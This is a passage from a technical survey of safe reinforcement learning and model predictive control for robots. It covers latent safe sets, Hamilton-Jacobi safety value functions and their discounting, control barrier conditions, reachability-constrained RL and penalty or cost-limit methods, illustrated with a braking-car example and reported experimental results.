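A list of past states is less useful when a robot's only observations are camera images. Checking a new state takes longer as the list grows, and balls around stored points represent sets of images poorly. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) replaced the density model with a neural-network classifier that works in a latent space.

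LS3 first trains an encoder to compress a 64 by 64 pixel colour image into 32 numbers, and a decoder to reconstruct the image from them. Other networks use the compressed state to predict what happens next, how much reward remains, whether the robot has reached its goal and whether it has violated a constraint. To learn to predict violations, LS3 needs examples of them as well as successful demonstrations.

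These dynamics networks were small, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. By 2026 researchers were using newer designs, such as the video world model in *SafeDojo* (2026) and Younger's model, which learns to predict the encoding of the next observation without reconstructing the observation itself.

The safety classifier g(s) estimates the probability that state s belongs to a successful run. The obvious training target would be 1 for every state in a successful run and 0 for every other state. But if a run goes well for 40 steps and then fails, this would label the first 40 states unsafe as well. Wilcox and colleagues therefore used a recursive target:

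> target for s(t) = max(1 if s(t) belongs to a successful run and 0 otherwise, γ g(s(t+1))),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the next state is safe, the current one probably is too, because the robot has just shown that it can get from one to the other.

Suppose the third state of a failed run resembles states from successful runs, so g is 1 there. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.9 for the second state and, once the classifier has learned that value, 0.81 for the first. With γ = 0.3, the targets are only 0.3 and 0.09. An overestimate spreads backwards in the same way, so one mistake can make several earlier states look safe.

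Wilcox and colleagues used γ = 0.9 for pushing three blocks and 0.3 for simpler navigation and reaching tasks. Without the recursive target, LS3 did about as well on navigation, but it learned much more slowly on reaching and performed significantly worse on pushing.

### How firm the constraints are

At each step, LS3 plans three to five steps ahead with CEM. It draws 1,000 or 2,000 action sequences per round and simulates each one 20 times. The last state must be in the learned safe set with high probability, and the probability of a violation at each earlier state must be at most 20%. This limit applies to each state separately, so a plan with five independent 20% risks would pass despite a 67% chance of at least one violation.

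The safe set contains the states where g is above a threshold, which usually starts at 0.8. If CEM finds no plan that satisfies the terminal constraint, LS3 multiplies the threshold by 0.8 and searches again. Three reductions lower a threshold of 0.8 to about 0.41. LS3 therefore accepts less certain final states until it finds a new plan, whereas SafeMPC follows its last successful plan when it can't find a new one.

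A stricter threshold generally helped on the pushing task, but one that was too strict reduced performance because the planner exploited errors in the classifier. A horizon of three steps worked best. With one step, the robot stayed so close to the safe set that it eventually stopped improving, and with too many, it relied on inaccurate predictions and often failed.

### What the latent safe set changed

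Wilcox and colleagues compared LS3 with a version without the safe set. The rates below cover all training attempts and are averaged over ten training runs.

| Task | Success with safe set | Success without | Violations with safe set | Violations without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 98.8% | 81.8% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Reaching | 87.0% | 73.6% | 10.2% | 24.7% |
| Pushing | 64.8% | 36.6% | 10.7% | 12.2% |

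The safe set increased success on every task, most of all on pushing. It more than halved the violation rate on navigation and reaching. On pushing, the violation rates with and without the safe set differed by 1.5 percentage points, which is well within the statistical uncertainty.

Soft actor-critic, a standard model-free method, violated constraints less often than LS3 on the pushing task. Wilcox and colleagues started it from the demonstrations, and it succeeded in 42.5% of attempts and violated a constraint in 3.3%. They explain that it completed the task less often and so spent less time near states where it could violate a constraint, for example by pushing a block off the table.

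On the navigation task, soft actor-critic had a violation rate of only 0.6%, almost the same as that of LS3, but it never reached the goal. On pushing, its lower success rate may not fully explain its lower violation rate, because it had about 8 violations for every 100 successes, while LS3 had about 17. Settling the question would require comparing violations over equal time near the edge of the table.

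Wilcox and colleagues also tested LS3 on the da Vinci robot, which had to guide a cable around an obstacle using camera images. LS3 learned to do this more efficiently than its demonstrator. Two model-free methods failed to learn the task and violated constraints more often than LS3. The test used only three training runs per method.

### Past success is not invariance

The guarantees of learning MPC depend on a control invariant safe set, and past successes don't provide one if the set also includes states near the recorded ones. The parking car example shows this even with exact dynamics. Suppose the safe set contains every state within distance 1 of a state from the eleven-step run, and the car is at (7, 1) with a two-step horizon. The car could coast for two steps to (9, 1), where Q = 1, or it could accelerate and then brake, passing through (8, 2) to (10, 1). The second plan stays within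 the position limit and ends at distance 1 from the parked state (10, 0), where Q = 0.

If the learned Q is also close to 0 at (10, 1), the planner will choose the second plan and accelerate to (8, 2). From there, even full braking takes the car to position 10 at speed 1 and then to 11, although every plan up to that point satisfied the constraints.

A smaller radius would remove this trap, but no positive radius is small enough in general. The car's faster seven-step run passes through (7, 2), from which full braking stops it exactly at 10. Any higher speed at that position would cause a crash, so every ball around (7, 2) contains unsafe states. As a robot improves, its successful runs may pass closer to such limits, which makes the balls around their states more dangerous.

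A recorded success also depends on the policy that achieved it. Hao and colleagues therefore define a separate set for each policy, containing the states from which that policy never causes a violation. SAVED and LS3 keep updating the models their policies use, and neither includes a backup policy that could repeat an old success. Even the old policy might fail under different disturbances.

Thananjeyan (2022) acknowledges in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* that the theoretical guarantees no longer hold when the dynamics are unknown, although the experiments suggest that some of the guaranteed properties persist in practice. The evidence is uneven, since SAVED never violated a constraint in its navigation tests but LS3 did in about one in nine block-pushing attempts.

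A safe set made from successes can also be too small, because it leaves out states where the robot was safe but didn't finish its task. Thananjeyan contrasts it with a much larger set, which a robot can learn from past failures by estimating how likely each state is to lead to a violation.

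## Safety value functions (from 2019)

A safe set only classifies each state as safe or unsafe. A *safety value function* V assigns each state the lowest safety margin the system will reach from there if it acts as safely as possible. If V is zero or more, the system can stay safe; if V is negative, a violation is unavoidable. Control engineers have long computed V for small systems with known dynamics. In 2019, a change to the underlying equation made it possible to estimate V for larger systems with reinforcement learning.

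### The worst margin ahead

The *safety margin* l(s) is zero or more if state s is in the constraint set C and negative if it isn't. For a robot arm it could be the distance to the nearest obstacle, and for the braking car it is 10 − p. The safety value is the smallest margin on the best path:

> V(s(0)) = max over all action sequences of min{l(s(0)), l(s(1)), l(s(2)), …}

The minimum has no time limit, so V accounts for accidents far beyond any planning horizon.

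The braking car's safest course is to brake fully, and its margin then shrinks until it stops. V is therefore the margin at the stopping point:

> V(p, v) = 10 − p − v(v+1)/2

The value is 0 at (4, 3), where the car can only just stop in time, and −3 at (7, 3), where a crash is unavoidable.

A recursive equation makes it unnecessary to compare endless action sequences. The smallest margin on a path is either the current margin or the smallest margin on the rest of the path, whichever is lower. No action can change the current margin, so the agent should maximise the rest:

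> V(s) = min{l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

This is the *safety Bellman equation*. At (4, 3) the margin is 6. Braking leads to (7, 2), where V is 0, while coasting leads to a state where V is −3 and accelerating to one where V is −7. The highest of these values is 0, so V(4, 3) = min{6, 0} = 0.

V defines both a safe set, the states where V(s) ≥ 0, and a backup policy, which takes the action with the highest next value. From any state in the safe set, this policy leads to another state in the set, so the set is control invariant. It is the largest such set because a violation is unavoidable from every other state.

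A task value function adds up costs over time, and a limit on expected total cost treats safety the same way, but V records only the worst safety margin in a run. Suppose one car stays 2 metres from the nearest obstacle for 100 steps, while another stays 10 metres away for 99 steps and is 1 metre inside an obstacle on the last step. The second car has the larger average margin, 9.89 metres against 2, but its worst margin is −1 metre. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object to cost limits because such limits spread a danger that exists at one moment over the whole run. V also distinguishes a comfortable run from a near miss, whereas a count of violations is zero for both.

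The idea comes from *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a branch of control theory that works out which states a system can reach or avoid. In continuous time, f gives the rate at which the state changes, and V(s, t) is the worst margin between time t and a fixed end time. The safety Bellman equation then becomes a partial differential equation:

> min{∂V/∂t + max over a of ∇V·f(s, a), l(s) − V} = 0

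Either the current margin l is the worst along the best path, so that V = l, or V stays constant along that path. The theory can also allow for disturbances. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this version as a game in which the controller picks the best action and an opponent picks the most harmful disturbance.

Engineers traditionally solve the equation on a grid of states. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at six state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid for the braking car has 10,000 points, and the grid for a six-variable system has a trillion.

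### A discount that makes the value learnable

Reinforcement learning can avoid the grid by updating an estimate of V at the states an agent visits. Each update replaces the estimate at s with the right-hand side of the equation, using the current estimate for the next state. The estimates reliably converge if every update is a *contraction*, meaning it brings any two estimates closer together. Updates from the safety Bellman equation aren't contractions, and the equation can have false solutions. For example, if no margin is ever below −100, then V = −100 in every state also satisfies the equation, and updates that start from this estimate never change it.

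Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

> V(s) = (1−γ) l(s) + γ min{l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a))}

With discounting, two estimates that differ by at most d differ by at most γd after an update, so the equation has one solution and the updates converge to it. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, by Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, had also used discounting to obtain a contraction. According to Ganai and colleagues, the 2019 method handled 18 state variables, and a successor had handled 112 by 2022.

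The discount has a price, because it mixes the current margin into the value and makes states look safer than they are. Suppose the braking car is at (1, 4). Full braking takes it through 5, 8 and 10 to a stop at 11, so its true value is −1. The discounted values follow by working backwards from the last state:

| State | Margin | True V | V with γ = 0.9 | V with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 9 | −1 | +0.86 | −0.80 |
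| (5, 3) | 5 | −1 | −0.05 | −0.90 |
| (8, 2) | 2 | −1 | −0.61 | −0.96 |
| (10, 1) | 0 | −1 | −0.90 | −0.99 |
| (11, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With γ = 0.9, a state where a violation is unavoidable has a positive value. For this car, the discounted value equals the average final margin if the run could end at each step with probability 1−γ. The run would then end before the violation 34% of the time, often with a large margin, and these margins outweigh the small overshoot in the other runs.

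A state's margin l is never below its true value V, so mixing in l can only raise the computed value. The discounted equation therefore classifies every safe state as safe, but also some states from which failure is unavoidable.

Setting γ = 0.99 gives (1, 4) the right sign, but the sign can still be wrong for a faster car. The state (−34, 9) has a discounted value of +0.62, even though full braking from there also ends at 11. A faster car needs a γ closer to 1, just as it needed a longer planning horizon, but raising γ slows learning. An error is guaranteed to halve within 7 updates when γ = 0.9, but only within 69 when γ = 0.99. In practice, researchers raise γ gradually during training.

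Another form of discounting keeps the sign correct:

> V(s) = min{l(s), γ max over a of V(f(s, a))}

It gives (1, 4) a value of −0.66 with γ = 0.9, but it gives every safe state a value of exactly 0. It therefore no longer measures how safe a state is, and even a tiny learning error can make a safe state's value negative.

The direction of the bias also depends on the task. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies a discount to tasks where the system must reach a target and stay safe. For these tasks, the discounted set never includes a state from which the system would fail, and it approaches the true set as γ approaches 1.

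Researchers were still working on the discount in 2026. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the 2019 version ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) derives a learning rule whose solution exactly matches a discounted value from reachability theory.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, point out that γ controls both how stable learning is and how accurate its result is. Their alternative draws a random number of steps n, averaging 1/(1−λ), and takes the worst margin the robot met during those steps. With probability δⁿ, it also includes the current estimate for the state at the end. Any δ below 1 makes the update a contraction, while accuracy depends on λ, so a designer can improve either stability or accuracy without giving up the other.

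They used λ = 0.99, which makes n average 100 steps before it is capped, to predict falls and collisions for a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. In simulation and on the real robot, the predictions were more accurate than those from the one-step discounted equation. However, the method evaluates the robot's existing policy, so it doesn't find the safest way to act.

### Three ways to use the value in a planner

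A planner can apply the safety value function V to the last state of a plan or to every step, or include it in the objective. These choices can lead to different plans even when V is exact.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, use V as a terminal constraint:

> V(s(H)) ≥ 0

If V and the model are exact, planning is provably recursively feasible from every starting state where V ≥ 0. Unlike learning MPC, this method doesn't need a successful first run, because the planner can always start with the actions that keep V from becoming negative. For the braking car, V ≥ 0 is the same terminal constraint as before, p + v(v+1)/2 ≤ 10.

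Wang and colleagues tested the constraint on a simulated robot arm with 14 state variables and weakened motors, which had to carry a heavy load around an obstacle. Computing V on a grid was infeasible, so they trained a neural network to approximate it from the arm's equations of motion. They compared the constraint with ordinary MPC and with a safety filter that used the same V to correct ordinary MPC's actions. The table gives the share of 100 runs without a collision. Each planning step is 0.04 seconds.

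| Planning horizon | Ordinary MPC | V as terminal constraint | V in a safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 steps | 70% | 81% | 83% |
| 10 steps | 81% | 84% | 88% |
| 12 steps | 83% | 84% | 90% |
| 15 steps | 84% | 88% | 82% |

V helped most when the horizon was short. With a 15-step horizon, the difference between the terminal constraint and ordinary MPC could easily be due to chance. The constraint reduced task performance in most settings. With an eight-step horizon, the arm's average distance from its goal was 0.40 metres instead of 0.35, and planning took 29 milliseconds instead of 13.

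On a real robot arm with a virtual obstacle, 8 of 10 trials were safe with the terminal constraint, compared with 4 of 10 with the filter and 3 of 10 with ordinary MPC. Ten trials per method are too few to show that planning with V is safer than filtering with it, and the two were about equally safe in simulation.

Applying V ≥ 0 at every planned step seems stricter, but it adds nothing if V is exact. A state from which the system can safely reach the end of the plan must itself have V ≥ 0. A *control barrier condition* is stricter because it limits how quickly the margin can shrink:

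> h(s(k+1)) ≥ (1−η) h(s(k)) for k = 0, …, H−1

Here h is a *control barrier function*, which is nonnegative in the states where the system must stay, and η is a number above 0 and at most 1. With η = 0.5, each step can reduce h by at most half. With η = 1, the condition requires only that h never becomes negative.

Suppose the braking car starts at (0, 0) and uses h = V with η = 0.5. It accelerates to (1, 2), where V is 6. Accelerating again would reduce V to 1, which the terminal constraint permits, but the barrier condition requires at least 3. The car therefore coasts, never exceeds speed 2 and stops at 9. It can't move forward to 10 because that would use up all its remaining margin in one step. The barrier condition is more conservative than the terminal constraint, so the car gives up the last unit of distance but stays farther from the limit.

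Keeping a distance can also improve performance. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath, 2020) simulated a vehicle moving around a circular obstacle and compared the barrier condition with a rule that only forbade entering the obstacle.

| Rule | Planning horizon | Closest distance to obstacle | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|
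| Barrier, η = 0.1 | 5 steps | 1.48 | 7.62 |
| Barrier, η = 0.3 | 5 steps | 0.44 | 8.31 |
| Barrier, η = 0.5 | 5 steps | 0.11 | 8.81 |
| No entry | 5 steps | no permitted plan | – |
| No entry | 7 steps | 0.00 | 9.10 |
| No entry | 30 steps | 0.00 | 8.53 |

With a low η, the vehicle turned early and needed less control effort. Even with a 30-step horizon, the simpler rule had no noticeable effect until the vehicle was close to the obstacle. Each of these 30-step plans took about twice as long to compute as a five-step plan with the barrier.

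Zeng and colleagues based h on distance alone, ignoring speed, so their condition doesn't guarantee that a permitted plan will exist at the next step. In the braking-car example, with h = 10 − p and η = 0.5, the car at (4, 3) can move to 7, which halves its margin from 6 to 3. The next step must leave a margin of at least 1.5, but even with braking the car moves 2 units and leaves only 1. The planner then has no permitted plan, although full braking would still stop the car in time. This can't happen with h = V, because braking never reduces V.

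The third option is to add w·V(s(H)) to the objective, with a weight w that the designer chooses. Suppose the braking car has a two-step horizon and maximises its final position plus this term. At (4, 3), coasting and then braking ends at position 10 with V = −3, for a score of 10 − 3w. Braking twice ends at 9 with V = 0, for a score of 9. The car brakes in time only if w is above 1/3. If w is above 1, however, a car parked at 0 never sets off, because moving one unit forward lowers the safety term by more than the distance adds to the score.

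A suitable weight therefore depends on the task. If the reward per unit of distance were ten times as large, both thresholds would be ten times as high. Penalising only negative values of V would let the parked car move, but a large enough reward could still outweigh the penalty for a violation.

*Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) learns a value function that estimates the future cost in a task with obstacles. It uses this estimate as the terminal cost but keeps the obstacles as hard constraints on the planned steps. On an industrial arm, the value function helped the planner avoid getting stuck in local optima. The hard constraints applied even in states the value function hadn't been trained on, but only within the planning horizon.

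### Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning

Yu and colleagues replaced the single weight with a separate weight for each state. Their method, Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL), trains a policy directly instead of planning with a model. They use the opposite sign convention, so zero or less means safe and the safety value is the largest future violation. The formulas below keep the earlier convention.

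RCRL evaluates the policy that the agent is learning, not the safest possible one. Write Vᵖ(s) for the worst margin the agent will meet from s if it follows policy p. It satisfies

> Vᵖ(s) = min{l(s), Vᵖ(s′)},

where s′ is the next state under that policy. An agent that always maximised V would be as safe as possible but would ignore its task. The braking car, for instance, would stop and stay where it was. RCRL instead searches for the policy that will

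> maximise the expected reward from starting states where V(s) ≥ 0
>
> subject to Vᵖ(s) ≥ 0 for each of those states.

The policy can take any action to increase reward as long as that action doesn't lead to a later constraint violation. From starting states where no policy can satisfy the constraint, it should only minimize the violation.

The agent doesn't know in advance which states are doomed. RCRL therefore trains the policy to maximise the average of

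> expected reward from s + λ(s) Vᵖ(s)

over all starting states. A second network sets the weight λ(s). It raises the weight where Vᵖ(s) is negative and lowers it, though never below zero, where Vᵖ(s) is positive. In a doomed state the weight keeps growing up to a large cap, until the reward there hardly matters.

Yu and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a local optimum of the constrained problem. The proof requires the value estimates to be updated fastest, the policy more slowly and the weights slowest. It also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that some policy satisfies the constraint from every starting state where this is possible. If the starting states cover the largest safe set, any policy that satisfies the constraint is safe when started from any state in that set.

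These results don't directly apply to the experiments, which used neural networks and continuous states. The convergence proof also relies on the discounted equation, so if γ stays below 1, a state can satisfy the learned constraint even though the policy will eventually cause a violation from there.

The first test was a continuous version of the braking car, with limits on position and speed in both directions. The set of states that RCRL learned to keep safe closely matched the largest safe set computed by a numerical solver. MPC with a terminal constraint also came close, while MPC with a control barrier function found a smaller set.

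In the second test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle of radius 1 centred at height 1 while staying between heights 0.5 and 1.5, so it had to cut off the top and bottom of the circle. Over five training runs, RCRL learned to do this without violations and otherwise followed the circle closely. Two methods that penalised violations or limited the expected total violation earned more reward but broke the height limits. A method with a hand-designed barrier function stayed within the limits but only flew horizontally, because it treated every state with vertical motion as unsafe. This result reflects a badly chosen barrier function more than a weakness of barrier conditions in general.

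The last tests used Safety-Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals while avoiding obstacles. The robots received 76 or 112 sensor readings instead of a full description of the state. RCRL had the fewest violations and earned similar or higher reward than the other constrained methods.

RCRL is designed to produce a policy that is safe after training, but the agent violates constraints while it learns. Yu and colleagues report that there are more violations early in training because the agent explores the edge of the safe set instead of staying well inside it. They suggest using a dynamics model to make exploration safer.

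### Updating the safe set as the model improves

The safety value function V depends on the dynamics, so a heavier load or weaker brakes can make a precomputed safe set wrong. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, by Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, presents a Hamilton-Jacobi safety layer that works with any learning algorithm and needs only approximate knowledge of the system. But updating V on a grid took about 2 seconds even for a system with two state variables.

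Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, found a way to do this for larger systems. They assume that the equations of motion are known except for a few parameters, such as the mass at the end of an arm. Before operation, they use the discounted equation to train a safety policy in simulation with many different parameter values. The policy takes the estimated parameters as an input, so it can adapt when the estimate changes. During operation, the robot does the following at every step:

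1. Simulate the safety policy from the current state for T steps, once for each plausible parameter value.
2. Take the smallest margin in any of these simulations as the safety value.
3. If the value is at least a small buffer ε, carry out any action the task controller chooses. Otherwise, follow the safety policy.
4. Use the resulting movement to update the estimated parameters and the range of plausible values.

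Shih and colleagues prove that this estimate never exceeds the true safety value over T steps if the list of plausible parameter values is finite and includes the true one. This is because the learned safety policy can't do better than the best one, and the worst simulation can't have a larger margin than the simulation with the true parameters. An imperfect policy therefore makes the safe set smaller but not unsafe. Simulation also removes the discount bias. At (1, 4), four simulated steps of full braking would be enough to reveal the violation. However, the guarantee covers only T steps and doesn't strictly hold when the parameter can take any value in a continuous range.

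A simulated vehicle with a constant speed and adjustable steering shows why updating helps. The vehicle's true speed was 2 m/s, but with a safe set based on its initial estimate of 1.8 m/s, it turned too late and hit an obstacle. With a cautious set covering speeds from 1.2 to 2.4 m/s, it avoided the obstacle but missed its goal. When it started with the cautious set and narrowed the range as it moved, it reached the goal safely because better knowledge of the dynamics made it less conservative.

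For model-based reinforcement learning, Shih and colleagues require the safety value to be at least ε at every planned step. The planner looks only H steps ahead, but each safety value covers T steps, and T can be much larger than H because increasing T adds no actions to the search. If the planner finds no plan that meets the requirement, the robot follows the safety policy.

The safety constraint was tested on a simulated two-joint arm, with the exact mass at the arm's end unknown to the planner. In 100 runs with different goals, the arm hit an obstacle in 4% of runs with the constraint and 21% without it. It reached its goal in 93% of runs with the constraint and 77% without. The constraint improved task performance here because a collision ended the run.

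The method did less well on harder problems. A three-joint arm that was already moving near an obstacle at the start avoided it in only 39.5% of trials when the arm's mass was most uncertain, compared with 27.5% when it used a fixed estimate. Recalculating the safety value for the two-joint arm took 0.17 seconds per step, longer than the 0.1-second time step in the planning test.

### When the learned value is wrong

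Wang and colleagues' proof of recursive feasibility requires an exact V. If a planner instead uses an approximation U whose error is never more than e, it can ensure that every plan ends in a safe state by requiring U ≥ e at the end of each plan. But the states where U ≥ e may not form a control invariant set, so the planner can find a plan at one step and none at the next. It then needs a backup policy, and a policy that chooses the action with the highest U can fail even when e is small.

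In the braking car example, suppose U is 0.5 too low whenever the car is parked and 0.5 too high whenever it moves at speed 1. From (p, 1), braking leads to (p+1, 0), where the true value is 9 − p, and coasting leads to (p+1, 1), where it is 8 − p. U is 8.5 − p in both cases, so the two actions tie. If the policy breaks the tie by coasting, it will coast at every step until the car passes the limit, even though U is never off by more than 0.5. In general, each step can lose up to 2e of true safety value, and these losses can add up, so a larger buffer only delays the failure.

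Wang and colleagues used a buffer of 0.05 and found that a larger one could make the planning problem harder to solve. Even with this buffer, 72 of the 83 simulated runs in which their method failed did so after the solver couldn't satisfy the terminal constraint, although the arm had been inside the learned safe set until then. Gradient-based solvers have difficulty with learned values because these can change abruptly between neighbouring states.

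A designer can check whether a learned safe set is control invariant without knowing the true V. For a large system, however, the designer can again test only a sample of states, which does not prove anything about the states in between.

Shih and colleagues simulate the backup policy from the particular state the planner is considering, but this check is only as reliable as the dynamics model. A designer can also run the backup policy from randomly chosen states in the learned safe set. If it stays safe from all of 1,000 such states, the designer can be 95% confident that it would fail from fewer than 0.3% of the states in the set. That percentage doesn't apply to the states a planner chooses, because a planner can exploit errors in a learned safe set just as it exploits errors in a dynamics model.

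## Penalties and cost limits on imagined trajectories (from 2021)

A safety value function records the worst margin along a path, while reward adds up over time, so an agent has to learn the two separately. Many methods avoid this by giving every violation a cost that also adds up. The agent imagines trajectories in its learned model and estimates the total reward and total cost of each. It then either penalizes violations by subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward, or rejects trajectories whose total cost exceeds a limit.

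### Weighing a risk or limiting it

Suppose a planner has three plans to choose from:

| Plan | Reward | Risk of a violation | Score with penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.10 | 10 − 0.10λ |
| B | 8 | 0.01 | 8 − 0.01λ |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A risk limit of 0.05 rules out A, and the planner chooses B over C because B has the higher reward. With a penalty instead of a limit, the planner chooses A if λ is below about 22, B if λ is between about 22 and 500, and C if λ is above 500.

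As with a weighted safety value, the right λ depends on the scale of the reward. The limit selects plan B at any scale, but it treats all risks below it as equal. The planner would therefore choose a plan with reward 8.1 and risk 0.049 over plan B, although that plan has almost five times the risk and only slightly more reward.

A limit can select some plans that no penalty would. If B had reward 5 and risk 0.05, it would beat A only with λ above 100 and C only with λ below 40, so no λ would select it. The limit of 0.05 still would. An agent that may choose at random could do better by taking A and C half the time each, which gives an average reward of 6.5 at the same average risk.

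### How large a penalty has to be

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculated a penalty large enough to keep an agent safe. In their setting, an agent that breaks a rule receives a reward of −C at every step from then on. Choosing the penalty is difficult because it may come long after the mistake. A car that has just passed its last chance to brake can keep collecting reward until it hits the wall, and the agent discounts later rewards, including the penalty, by a factor γ per step.

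They therefore assume that an unavoidable violation happens soon. Let K be the largest number of steps between an action that makes a violation unavoidable and the violation itself, whatever the agent does in between. For a braking car that cannot exceed speed V, K is V+1, the same as the planning horizon that is long enough for that car. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, the penalty is large enough when

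> C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^K − r_max.

The proof compares two totals. After the fatal action, the agent can earn at most r_max for K steps before the penalties begin, so its discounted total is at most

> [r_max (1 − γ^K) − C γ^K] / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and earn at least r_min at every step, for a total of at least r_min/(1−γ). The condition on C makes this total larger than the total after the fatal action, so an agent that maximises its total reward will never take the fatal action if a safe one is available.

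The required penalty C grows exponentially with K. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, C has to be above 0.11 when K = 10, 1.7 when K = 100 and 151 when K = 500.

This result assumes that the agent knows the dynamics. For a learned model, Thomas and colleagues have the model predict a set of possible next states, which they assume always contains the true one. The agent values each action by the worst state in the set, so the estimate never exceeds the action's true value. An unsafe action therefore has an estimated value below r_min/(1−γ). If any action in the current state has an estimate at or above that threshold, the action with the highest estimate must be safe. Far from the agent's data, the predicted sets may have to be so large that no action reaches the threshold, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee safety.

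The practical version, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, trains a policy on ten-step trajectories that an ensemble of neural networks predicts from recorded states. It calculates C from the rewards the agent has received so far. Using the worst of the networks' predictions made the agent too cautious to explore, so the algorithm averages over them instead, and the theorem therefore doesn't cover it.

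Thomas and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to run or hop without falling over or, in one case, without touching the ground with their heads. The method earned at least about as much reward as several model-free safe methods, with a fraction of their violations. With the penalty C set to 0, the same algorithm learned about as quickly but had more violations. Raising C by hand reduced violations further but slowed learning, although in theory a larger penalty does not harm an agent that has found the best policy.

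### Safe and still optimal

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that a penalty can make an agent safe without making it worse at its task. For every penalty above some finite value p*, all policies that are optimal with the penalty are safe from every state where safety is possible, and they earn as much reward as the best policy under the hard constraint.

The theorem has these conditions:

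- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The reward is bounded, and the agent discounts future reward.
- From every state where failure is unavoidable, it happens within a fixed time.
- An optimal policy exists, and the agent finds it exactly.

A large penalty is harmless under these conditions because a policy that never fails never incurs it, so its value stays the same. Adding a weighted safety value to a planner's objective, by contrast, also lowers the scores of safe states close to a limit, which is why a high weight kept the parked car in the braking example from ever setting off.

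Massiani and colleagues use a robot on a shelf to illustrate how large the penalty must be. The robot loses one point of reward per second while it drives towards the far end, where it can rest without losing points. If it drives off the near end, it gains a point per second while it falls, then breaks. They discount a reward one second away to 37% of its value. With a shelf of length 1 and a speed of 0.2, their formula gives a minimum penalty of 4.4 for a fall that lasts one second, but 295 for one that lasts five. A longer fall requires a larger penalty because the robot collects more reward before it breaks and the penalty is discounted more.

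A badly chosen reward can also raise the minimum penalty. In a second example, a satellite had to reach a target altitude without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When it earned a reward only for coming to rest at the target, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned the reward for being near the target altitude at any speed, the minimum penalty was 111 times the reward per step, because a satellite that was certain to fail could still collect reward as it passed the target altitude.

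Penalties work less well when a designer is willing to accept some risk. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for no reward or take a step that earns a reward but leads to failure. If the designer allows a small risk of failure, the best policy takes that step occasionally, at random. But the agent will always take the step if the penalty is low and never take it if the penalty is high. At one value in between, the agent scores the same however often it takes the step, so it has no reason to choose the best frequency.

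Random disturbances can cause a similar problem. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to systems where some policy is safe against every disturbance. If no policy is, even the best one sometimes incurs the penalty, and they expect a large penalty to reduce performance, as λ above 500 did when it moved the planner from B to C. It is an open question whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network only approximates the value function. Changing the network's estimate for an unsafe state can also change its estimates for safe states nearby.

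### Searching under a cost limit

If ordinary CEM discards every action sequence that exceeds a cost limit, it may have nothing left to learn from. Constrained CEM, which Wen and Topcu introduced in 2018, changes how the planner chooses which sequences to keep:

- If enough sequences in the batch meet the cost limit, it keeps those with the highest rewards among them.
- Otherwise, it ignores reward and keeps the sequences with the lowest costs in the whole batch.

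Suppose the planner keeps two plans from a batch of three, A, B and C. With a risk limit of 0.05, B and C qualify, and the planner keeps both. With a limit of 0.005, only C qualifies, so the planner ranks the plans by risk and keeps the two least risky, C and B. The next batch will contain more plans like these, and some may meet the limit.

The method needs no penalty weight, but the final plan can still exceed the limit. Some versions execute the average of the sequences they kept, and an average of safe routes can run into an obstacle. If no sequence meets the limit by the last round, the planner executes one of those with the lowest cost, because it has no backup policy.

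The planner also has to combine different predictions for the same plan into a single cost. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) uses the highest cost in any of the plan's simulated futures. For example, if four networks predict a cost of 0 and a fifth predicts 10, the plan fails a limit of 5, even though its average cost is only 2.

### When the model underestimates the cost

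A plan can meet its limit in the model and exceed it in reality. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the difference. A policy's true expected cost is at most its predicted cost plus a constant times the model error it meets along its imagined trajectories. If u(s, a) is at least as large as that error, it is therefore enough to replace the cost c(s, a) at each step with

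> c(s, a) + κ u(s, a)

for a large enough κ. Any policy that meets the limit with this inflated cost also meets it in reality. The penalty here applies to uncertainty, and the limit on cost remains.

For a task with finitely many states and actions, Ma and colleagues give a formula for u. With n recorded visits to a state-action pair, |S| states and |A| actions,

> u = √( |S| ln(4|S||A|/δ) / (8n) )

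is large enough everywhere with probability at least 1−δ. A slightly larger u covers every policy the agent tries during training, so with high probability none of them exceeds the limit.

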